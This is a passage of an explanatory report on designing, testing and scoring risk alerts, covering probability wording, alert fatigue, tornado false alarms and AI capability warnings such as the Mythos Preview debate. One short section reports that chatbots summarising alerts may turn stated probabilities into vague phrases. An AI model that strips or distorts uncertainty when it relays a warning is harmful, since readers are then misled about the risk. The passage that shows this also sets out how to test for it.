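Reluctance to use numbers does seem to fade. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had his Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its probability phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that the staff resisted at first, especially to percentages, which they thought would look like scientific measurements. They accepted scores out of ten more easily, and Barnes reported that people got used to them and paid closer attention to their judgements. He was assessing his own scheme, but it lasted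 eight years, longer than the Defense Intelligence Agency's use of percentages in the 1970s.

A harder objection to using numbers is that they may be wrong. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's intuitive percentages are poorly calibrated and usually overconfident. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the effects of using numbers in experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates became more cautious, less willing to back risky actions and more willing to gather information, the opposite of what critics had feared. But when the professionals had to make the estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters. An organisation that moves to numbers therefore needs to train the people who produce them and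 track their accuracy.

Using numbers also affects the sender's credibility. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments in which forecasters gave an event a low probability. If the event then happened, forecasters who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had used words. If it did not happen, those who had used words kept more. A rare danger usually does not happen, so a warning centre that uses numbers would have slightly less credibility in ordinary years than one that uses words, but more after a disaster. That seems worthwhile, since people most need to believe the next warning after a disaster.

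Collins and Mandel also found that words imply a recommendation more clearly than numbers do. "A real possibility" suggests that the reader should act, while "30 per cent" does not. This matters a good deal for a bare forecast, but much less for an alert level that already lists who does what.

### Colour

None of these experiments tested colours, and a designer should not assume that colours need less testing than words. Most people know from traffic lights that red is worse than green, but other colours have no fixed rank. Yellow is the lowest of Britain's weather warnings but was the middle level of the American terrorism scale. The American scale also put blue above green, for no reason a reader could have guessed. In France's old Vigipirate plan, red was the third level of four, below scarlet.

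Yellow and orange are easy to tell apart on a chart of all the levels, but an alert on a phone or noticeboard usually shows only one of them, and the reader has to remember whether it is the lower or the higher. About one man in twelve of northern European descent, and one woman in two hundred, has trouble telling reds from greens, and many of them also find orange hard to tell from yellow-green. Colours are also lost when an alert is printed in black and white.

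Colour is still useful for catching the eye, but it should never be the only thing that identifies a level. Printing "Level 3 of 4" on the orange badge shows the order to colour-blind readers and to anyone who has never seen the chart.

### Alerts that arrive second-hand

Many people will hear of an alert from a colleague, a news story or a chatbot. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, had people listen to economic forecasts and pass them on in voice messages. Other people heard either the original or the retelling and reported what they believed. The claims mostly survived retelling, but information about their reliability was lost much more often, however the researchers paid people to pass the forecasts on. Leaked British threat assessments lost their caveats in the same way.

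The American rule that likelihood and confidence belong in separate sentences prevents one misreading, but it also lets people drop the confidence sentence when they repeat the warning. A wide range puts some of the doubt in the claim itself, so "a 5 to 40 per cent chance" is harder to pass on without its uncertainty than "a 20 per cent chance. Our confidence is low." None of these experiments compared the two forms, so a sender should print both the range and the confidence sentence and test which one people still include after several retellings.

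Language models now do much of this retelling, and the way they summarise may change with each release. A warning centre can check them in an afternoon by giving the draft alert to the four or five chatbots its readers use most, asking each for a two-sentence summary several times, and counting how often the probability, the period and the confidence stay unchanged. A model that turns "1 to 5 per cent" into "a small but real risk" leaves readers to work out the probability from a phrase, as the IPCC's readers did in 2009.

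### Testing a draft on its readers

The designer should test the scale on the people who will receive the alerts. Colleagues who helped to write it already know what it means, and analysts read phrases differently from the public. If only a dozen duty officers will receive the alerts, the designer should test all of them. For a larger audience, about a hundred people for each version is enough. If 80 of 100 people answer a question correctly, the true figure is probably between 72 and 88 per cent. With 25 people, a score of 80 per cent would give a range of 64 to 96 per cent. The sample should include some colour-blind readers and some who are uncomfortable with numbers, since in Wintle and colleagues' experiment people with weaker number skills gave answers further from the official bands.

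Each person should see a randomly chosen version, for example the phrase followed by its range or the range followed by its phrase. Nobody should see the chart of levels beforehand unless real alerts will always include it.

| Task for the reader | Error it detects | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Give the lowest, best and highest percentage the alert could mean, and the period it covers | Extreme phrases drifting to the middle | 80% of best estimates inside the band; 80% name the right period |
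| Put shuffled cards, one for each level, in order | Colours or names with no obvious order | 95% with no mistake |
| Decide whether harm has already happened | An incident level read as a capability level, or the reverse | 90% correct |
| Say what you would do now, and who else should act | A level with no clear task | 90% name the listed action |
| Finish "This level is in force because ..." | Wording that suggests nothing will happen | 80% give a reason for concern |
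| Tell someone else about the alert the next day | Lost likelihood or confidence | 70% of listeners get the likelihood right |

The mark of 80 per cent for the first task is demanding but possible, since Wintle and colleagues' readers reached 82 per cent when the range was given in brackets. The other marks are judgements. They are higher for order, harm and action because a mistake there leads someone to do the wrong thing, while a reader who says 25 per cent where the band ends at 20 will often still act correctly. For the top level, where a mistake does the most harm, a designer might reasonably ask for 95 per cent on every task.

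To test for the severity effect, the designer gives half the readers an alert about a minor danger and the other half an alert about a catastrophe, with the same probability in both. If the two groups' median estimates differ by more than the width of the band, the wording is too loose. An explicit comparison may help, such as "about as likely as a house fire in your street this year", provided the designer has checked that figure.

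If a version fails, the designer should reword it and test it on new readers, because people who have taken the test once have learned the answers. The designer should also repeat the first two tasks a year after launch with people who have never taken part, because by then readers will have formed their own idea of what each level means from the alerts they have received.

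## Keeping alerts from being ignored

People fail to respond to alerts because they get too many, because too many are false, or because the alerts don't include useful instructions. A warning centre that raises its threshold will send fewer alerts and usually fewer false ones, but this doesn't help readers who don't know what to do when one arrives. Those readers need better instructions, which won't help people who have stopped opening the messages.

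### Hospitals: repeated reminders

Published override rates for drug-safety alerts range from 49 to 96 per cent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 drug-interaction warnings in 2020. But their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 per cent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 per cent), so in about 60 per cent of overrides the doctor at least claimed to be following the advice.

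*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people who receive many alerts cannot pick out those that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to it. The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about vaccinations, tests and similar care, plus about 1,000 drug alerts.

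The clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. With each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting any one of them fell by 30 per cent. A clinician who accepts 20 per cent of reminders at three per visit would accept about 14 per cent at four and 10 per cent at five. About a quarter of the reminders were ones the clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and acceptance fell by 10 per cent for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88 per cent of its repeats.

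The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and there was little sign that clinicians became desensitised. Responses to only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then declined, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

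Their own study compared clinicians without assigning reminders at random, so those who received more may have differed in other ways. It also could not show how many of the rejected alerts deserved rejection, though many probably did. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified doing anything before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert did not matter for that patient. Those alerts were accurate, because the drugs did interact, but they required no new action.

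Grading alerts by severity may make people less likely to ignore them. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted the most severe warnings 100 per cent of the time at the hospital that graded its alerts and 34 per cent of the time at the one that did not. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected these rates. The system at the first hospital could also have blocked the prescriptions outright, in which case the 100 per cent rate would be weak evidence that doctors found the warnings more convincing.

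### Tornadoes: false alarms

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Many of these are difficult to avoid because tornadoes are rare and hard to detect. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

The most worrying evidence comes from Simmons and Sutter (*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, 2009). They compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), controlling for factors such as storm strength and the length of the warning. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) instead studied trust in the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015) telephoned 804 people within a month of a tornado or warning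 in their county and asked what they had done. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) asked 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states similar questions.

| Study | False alarms measured by | Response measured by | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio for the area | Deaths and injuries, 1986 to 2004 | 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries for each standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) | No data on what anyone did |
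| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impression of accuracy | Trust, and stated intentions | False alarms and misses both lower trust, and lower trust weakens intentions | Hypothetical responses |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio, and people's impression | Action people reported after a recent event | Less action where the official ratio was higher; no effect of people's impression | 11% response rate |
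| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio, and people's impression | Action people recalled | No effect of the official ratio; more action among those who thought false alarms common | Recruited online; counties much alike |

Trainor and colleagues found that a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action. The effect is modest, and they urge caution about it.

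The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. People have little idea of the official false alarm ratio. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated it at 39 per cent on average, when the average for their counties was about 88 per cent. People's impressions of false alarms may also reflect how closely they follow the weather. Someone who listens to every warning will notice more false alarms and also be readier to shelter, which would explain the odd finding that people who thought false alarms were common acted more.

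Lim and colleagues' respondents also varied little in their experience of false alarms. About 30 per cent lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, and most of the others lived in counties where the rate was nearly as high. Comparing people who faced false alarm rates of 85 and 100 per cent reveals little about how people would respond to a rate of 50 per cent. The time between the warning and the interview may also have affected the results, since people remember last month's storm better than one from years ago.

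Simmons and Sutter have the advantage of measuring deaths, the hardest outcome to misreport, but their result could have another cause. Counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the records do not capture, such as how many people have somewhere solid to shelter. On this evidence, false alarms probably reduce the response to warnings somewhat, but much less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. People keep responding to warnings that are wrong three times out of four when sheltering takes twenty minutes, but they may not be as patient with an alert that closes a factory.

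### The laboratory: a number beside the advice

An experiment can vary the false alarms and hold everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students managed winter road maintenance. On each of 60 nights, a student could spend $1,000 of play money on salting the roads, or save it and risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing (LeClerc, 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*). By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 20 per cent.

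A computer adviser recommended salting whenever the chance of frost reached a set threshold, which differed between groups. Some students also saw that chance as a percentage. The last two columns show the average expected cost per night of the students' decisions.

| Adviser's threshold | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Frosts it missed, of 18 | Cost, advice only | Cost, advice and percentage |
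|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students with no adviser also averaged $1,084, so advice at the 10 per cent threshold, which recommended salt on nearly every night, saved nothing. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent removed 11 false alarms and saved $16 a night, but that saving could be due to chance. Adding the percentage to the advice at the 20 per cent threshold saved $59, nearly half the gap between the average score at that threshold and the best possible score of $920. It also made students more likely to follow the advice.

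A percentage probably helps because it prepares people for false alarms. Someone told "salt tonight" who wakes to wet roads will think the adviser made a mistake, but someone also told there was a 25 per cent chance of frost will know that wet roads were the more likely outcome. In an earlier version of the experiment, students who had only the advice followed it for three nights on average before departing from it. Students did best with both the advice and the percentage. Those who saw the percentage without a recommendation salted too rarely when the chance of frost, such as 20 per cent, was only just high enough to justify salting.

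The students played for a few dollars in a single sitting, and no one could be hurt. The experiment covered only false-alarm rates from 53 to 68 per cent, so it cannot show what cutting the rate from 90 to 20 per cent would do.

### Phones: alerts people switch off

Someone who switches off emergency alerts on their phone misses the useful ones too, whereas a doctor who overrides an alert still sees the next one. American phones come with these alerts switched on, and owners can turn off all but National Alerts, according to AT&T's *Manage Wireless Emergency Alerts*. The system broadcasts in one direction, so the sender never learns whether a phone received the message.

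The best figures on how many people switch off alerts come from a survey that the research organisation RAND ran straight after a nationwide test in 2023 and describes in *Alerting the Nation* (2024). Of 80,171 adults, 17 per cent said they had switched some alerts off, according to the French bulletin Risques infos. The share was below 5 per cent in six states and 29.5 per cent in Texas. Texas also issues many Amber Alerts, which ask the public to look out for an abducted child. It sent 54 in 2025, more than a quarter of the national total, according to Hoodline's *Fed Up Texans Are Tuning Out Amber Alerts as Phones Keep Screaming* (2026). The national total tripled between 2016 and 2024.

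This fits the idea that frequent alerts drive people away, but data from one state can't establish it. Texans may distrust government messages for other reasons, and the survey relied on people remembering their own settings. Frequency may not be the main thing that annoys people. In *Opting Out*, Sutton and Wood (2025) drew on interviews with emergency managers and written answers from managers and the public, and traced warning fatigue to the relevance and content of messages as well as their frequency. An Amber Alert sent at two in the morning about a car 600 kilometres away can be accurate and urgent, but most people who receive it can't do anything about it.

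In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the system, proposed changes meant to make alerts more flexible and useful (FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; The Emergency Alert System* (2026)).

### Explaining a false alarm

When Trainor and colleagues asked their respondents what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen as predicted. Another 35 per cent described a warning without good cause, and a few of them spoke of lies. The weather service has no regular way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why, so people have to decide for themselves whether the sender was careless or had good reason to worry.

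False alarms can reduce trust in a warning office even when it is careful. Suppose a resident thinks the local weather office is equally likely to be careful, with a quarter of its warnings coming true, or careless, with one in twenty coming true. The probability of five false alarms in a row is 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, if the office is careful, and 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, if it is careless. After five false alarms, the resident should therefore lower the chance that the office is careful from 50 per cent to 24 ÷ (24 + 77), or about 24 per cent, although the office may have done nothing wrong. If the office shows after each false alarm that its radar had picked up a rotating storm, and that the storm weakened ten minutes later, the resident has evidence of care to weigh against the false alarms.

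There is little direct evidence that explaining false alarms helps. LeClerc cites a study of warning systems in cars that linked recognising the cause of a false alarm to tolerating it. Lim and colleagues found that when a tornado they had been warned about did not come, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and no more anger than before, so they would be fairly receptive to an explanation. However, when LeClerc told some students how the adviser worked out its recommendations, neither their trust nor their decisions improved. Those students received a general description of the method in advance. None of these studies tested explaining why a particular alarm was wrong, which is what people want to know.

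### Crying wolf about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, but headlines called the model "too dangerous to release", and many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

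OpenAI's warning was a false alarm for GPT-2. The full model was public within nine months and no flood of fakes followed, so the precaution can't have done much to prevent one. The danger OpenAI described was real but came with later models, including those used in the Russian influence campaigns among Gomez and colleagues' ten incidents. OpenAI could not say in advance how good a model had to be before fakes became a problem, so no one could check the warning.

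Seven years later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company warned that the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, so governments still listened to such warnings, even if GPT-2 had damaged their reputation.

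By 20 May, early fears about hacking with Anthropic's Mythos model were "looking overstated", according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested a rival OpenAI model was just as good at finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made a video about the danger, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

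Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was no better than GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

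Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations reported 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 level, and in May they reported 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

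Anthropic's warning was therefore right about writing exploits but unproven about finding flaws. Critics who faulted it because no catastrophe followed mistook a capability alert for a forecast of attacks. But Anthropic had claimed a leap in both abilities, so doubts about one spread to the other. The company also profits from a reputation for powerful models, so readers can reasonably discount its alarm about its own product.

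The two warnings differed most in what outsiders could check. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the restricted model and called it a step up in a field that was already improving fast (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The chosen organisations could also act on the warning by repairing their software before others had similar tools, but they did not have long. By late June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reported that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. Anyone who had waited in April to see whether the alarm was exaggerated would have lost most of the time the warning gave them to prepare.

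### Working rules

A warning centre should cap the number of alerts it sends to each recipient in a given period. The best evidence for a cap is a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which public health agencies sent messages to health workers. For each extra message a week, the odds of recalling the content fell by 41 per cent. If someone who gets one message a week has a 60 per cent chance of remembering it, the chance of remembering each message falls to 47 per cent at two a week, 34 at three and 24 at four. On average, the person remembers 0.6 messages at one a week, 0.9 at two, 1.0 at three and 0.9 at four, so adding a fourth message reduces the total they remember. Even a second message makes them less likely to remember the important one.

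The cap has to cover every alert a recipient gets, including repeats. A health ministry that hears from five AI developers can be overwhelmed even if each keeps to a modest limit, so one office should count the alerts from all of them. For AI capabilities, which change over months, two interrupting alerts a quarter seems a reasonable start, though no one has tested alerts this rare. A warning of imminent, severe harm should go out even after the cap is reached. Other notices can wait for a scheduled summary. If the centre keeps reaching the cap, it should raise a threshold or merge related alerts. One of the hospital doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed wanted alerts merged in this way, with a single alert when all the blood tests were back.

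Each alert should specify one action and go to people who can take it. "Install this update by Friday" is an alert, while "be aware that attackers are getting better" belongs in the summary. The system should withhold an alert if the recipient has already taken the action, which would have spared the doctors many of the warnings they clicked past.

Only the top one or two levels should interrupt people, whether with a siren, a phone call at night or a box they must close before they can keep working. Lower levels can go on a page that people check when they choose. A night call about a moderate danger makes people more likely to sleep through the next one, and may lead them to turn off alerts on their phones.

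After every false or partly correct alert, the centre should publish a short account within a fixed time, such as 30 days after the alert ends. The account should give the evidence available at the time, the stated probability, what happened and any change to the threshold. If precautions followed the alert, it should also admit that they may have prevented harm. For Mythos Preview, it might have read: "We warned of a leap in the ability to find and exploit flaws. Outside tests put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but they do not show whether it finds more than older models would for the same money. We restricted access, so we cannot tell how many attacks there would otherwise have been."

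## Checking the levels against what happened

A public account of a false alarm explains one case, but it cannot show whether warnings at that level come true as often as the level's definition implies. Warnings given at 70 per cent should be wrong three times in ten, so a warning centre can check its levels only by looking at many cases.

### Counting outcomes at each level

Take an invented centre that uses the American intelligence bands, in which "likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent. Over several years it issues 40 "likely" warnings, and 18 come true. At the middle of the band, 67.5 per cent, about 27 should have. Luck makes such counts vary, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation:

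√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

The standard deviation of the number of warnings that come true is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of warnings and *p* the chance that each comes true. For 40 warnings at 67.5 per cent, it is about 3. The centre's total was 9 below the expected 27, or three standard deviations. Bad luck alone would produce a shortfall that large well under one time in a hundred, so the label is overconfident.

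The centre might reply that all 40 warnings belonged at the bottom of the band, at 55 per cent. It should then have had 22 hits, and 18 is close enough that the shortfall could be bad luck. But readers who took "likely" to mean about two in three were still misled. Recording a percentage with each warning on the day it goes out would prevent this argument.

Eight warnings are too few to judge whether the centre's "likely" is accurate, even if only 4 come true. The centre should expect 5.4 hits, but if its "likely" were exactly right, it would still get 4 or fewer about one time in four. Forty warnings about a single hacking campaign are not much better, because they will mostly come true or fail together.

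The count also has to include the low levels, or it will leave out the misses. Suppose the centre rated another 60 cases "very unlikely" (5 to 20 per cent), and 6 of them happened.

| Level | Cases | Probability used | Expected to happen | Happened | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 40 | 67.5% | 27 | 18 | 0.298 |
| Very unlikely | 60 | 12.5% | 7.5 | 6 | 0.091 |
| All | 100 | | 34.5 | 24 | 0.174 |

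The last figure, 0.174, is the centre's Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The score has three parts:

Brier score = base-rate score − discrimination + calibration error

The base-rate score is what someone would get by giving every case the overall rate of 24 per cent, which is 0.24 × 0.76, or 0.182. Discrimination is the power to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. It depends on how far the outcomes at each level lie from the overall rate:

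0.4 × (0.45 − 0.24)² + 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.24)² = 0.029

Calibration error depends on how far the outcomes at each level lie from the stated probability:

0.4 × (0.675 − 0.45)² + 0.6 × (0.125 − 0.10)² = 0.021

The centre can sort its cases by risk, but its overconfidence cancels most of the benefit. If it had called the first group "roughly even" (45 to 55 per cent), its score would have improved from 0.174 to 0.154. Relabelling like this can fix calibration, but improving discrimination takes better evidence. Someone who rated all 100 cases at 24 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, but the ratings would not show which cases were riskier.

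The Brier score is a poor guide to very small probabilities. A forecaster who calls a 3 per cent danger impossible scores, on average, only 0.03², or 0.0009, worse than one who gives the correct probability. For catastrophes, the centre should also list and examine every event that happened while the alert was at its lowest level.

### The intelligence agencies' batting average

Between 1955 and 1962, American intelligence agencies reviewed more than 200 of their own estimates, in an effort led by Sherman Kent and his deputy, Abbot Smith. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) reports that the reviewers generally classed judgements as valid, flawed or impossible to determine, but kept no counts and left no clear record of their method. They found most of the main judgements valid. Their accounts of what went wrong were more useful than these ratings. Smith's 1958 review of the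 Soviet estimates named three serious failures, including the unrest in Eastern Europe in 1956, and traced the worst errors to resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change.

The reviews stopped in about 1962, and Kent wrote that his office was "much relieved". In *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith (1969) argued that a complete statistical audit was impossible. There were at least 25,000 judgements to check, and most were so easy that a high score would prove little. Many were conditional, such as predictions of how a country would respond to an American action that never took place. Smith also complained that readers ignored words like "probably" and called an estimate completely wrong if the predicted event did not happen.

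Four decades later, a Canadian unit showed that an office that states its probabilities can be audited. Alan Barnes's analysts had been putting numbers beside their phrases, and *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of the forecasts the analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent 94 per cent of the time. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who gave the base rate every time. If one picked at random an event that happened and one that did not, the analysts would have given the first a higher probability about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the invented centre.

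The Canadians' main fault was underconfidence. Events they rated likely happened even more often than they had forecast. Mandel and Barnes tried reading each 75 per cent as 90, each 90 as 100, and so on, which cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, though they tested this correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to. A warning office should not copy the step from 90 to 100, because the same step treats a 10 per cent danger as impossible.

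Barnes was helping to score his own unit's forecasts, although subject experts tracked the outcomes. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, and the main analysis left them out. When Mandel and Barnes put them back with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had made in words and found the same good calibration and underconfidence.

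*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgements about whether statements were true. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true 58 per cent of the time, and those they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others.

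Friedman also reversed some questions for half the officials. For instance, one half judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half judged the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 per cent, but they came to 110. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A team rating the chance of one particular attack should therefore also rate the other explanations for the same evidence.

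The two studies differ mostly in what they measured. The Canadians were writing considered reports on their own region, while Friedman's officials were answering 30 to 40 survey questions on many subjects, so his results describe intuition. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) had already warned against comparing the Canadian results with those of other studies as if the questions were alike. The two studies also recommend opposite corrections. An office that borrowed the Canadian correction could turn an overconfident forecast of 90 per cent into a certainty, so each office needs its own record of how accurate its forecasts were. Most intelligence organisations do not keep such a record, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

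### Australia's "probable"

Australia is unusual in attaching a numerical probability to a public threat level. Its five levels are not expected, possible, probable, expected and certain. The Australian Government's *Current National Terrorism Threat Level* defines "probable" as a greater than 50 per cent chance, over the coming year, of an attack on Australian soil or of someone planning one. ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, raised the level to "probable" in August 2024. On 14 December 2025 attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish event at Bondi Beach in Sydney.

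The attack is consistent with the level but is only weak evidence that the level was right. Suppose someone had thought the yearly chance of an attack was equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent. An attack is three times as probable in the second case, so afterwards that person should put a 75 per cent chance on the higher figure. But a badly wrong scale would often pass the same test. The attack also doesn't count as a separate confirmation for each day the level was in force, because a single event made all the twelve-month forecasts that covered 14 December come true.

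Even a year without an attack would not have refuted the level, because "attack planning" also counts. In its *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026), ASIO reported that the authorities had disrupted 28 major plots since September 2014, or about two and a half a year. If plots arise independently at that rate, more than nine years in ten will contain at least one. The definition would then be met in almost any year, whether or not an attack was likely.

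The Bondi attack also doesn't show how well ASIO did its job. The agency told the Senate that it had not known the attackers were planning anything. A threat level can be correct even when ASIO misses a plot, because the level is a judgement about the whole country, while detecting a plot requires judgements about particular people. ASIO's director-general, Mike Burgess, cautioned that what looks obvious in retrospect may not have been obvious at the time, and left it to a royal commission to determine whether mistakes were made.

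In June 2026 Burgess announced that politically motivated violence was becoming "more likely than 'probable' suggests", as Xinhua's *Australia facing unprecedented number of terror threats* (2026) reported. This makes little sense under the written definition, since "probable" covers any chance greater than 50 per cent, including 95 per cent. But he could not raise the level to "expected", because that requires intelligence about a specific attack and ASIO had none. "Probable" depends on likelihood and "expected" on the kind of evidence, so a higher likelihood alone cannot move the level from one to the other. Rintoul's *Tony Burke says country's terror threat level system under review* reported that the home affairs minister called "probable" a spectrum and confirmed the review.

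The review could make the scale testable by having ASIO record separate percentage chances of an attack and of a major plot every three months. The review would also have to define a major plot. Burgess counted 31 major plots since 2014 and, separately, "scores" of less advanced cases, including 14 since Bondi. Rintoul's article wrongly called those 14 cases major plots.

### Why warnings about AI are hard to score

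Severe harm from AI has been rare, but that is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Even if developers had released 100 models without a catastrophe, the chance of one at each release could still be 3 per cent, because at that rate 100 releases would pass without a catastrophe about one time in twenty. A developer that rates its risk at 0.01 per cent therefore can't defend the figure by pointing out that nothing has happened yet.

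Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. Marchio quotes a 1961 review of the estimates on India, which noted that some forecasts had failed because American policy changed after an estimate, "or perhaps even because of" it. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview raises the same problem. A sender can partly solve it by giving two probabilities, one if nobody acts and one if the listed precautions are in place. The centre later scores whichever applied. Sometimes it can score both, for example when some developers add filters and others release similar models without them, though those developers may also differ in other ways.

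The third difficulty is unclear outcomes, which are common even where people try to avoid them. When the American agencies tallied their political forecasts for a year in the 1970s, half the events never resolved. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the evidence. It concluded that a forecast date means little unless the target is precise and the measurements are comparable over time. Changing a scale can also leave forecasts without a clear outcome. In a 2025 survey, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI's rating for persuasion would rise from "medium" to "high". OpenAI then removed the category, so nobody could score the answers.

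An alert should name the event, the period and the person who will decide whether the event happened. That person should not work for the team that issued the alert.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of disaster because the dates for many of them have passed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the contest for professional forecasters that produced the 2021 forecast in the table. The 2022 forecast comes from a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The others come from the 2025 survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses its 421 respondents.

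| What people forecast | Made | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | About 50% | Far too low |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters); 8.6% (experts) | Yes | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
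| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk reaches "high" | 2025 | 30% chance | Yes | Too low |
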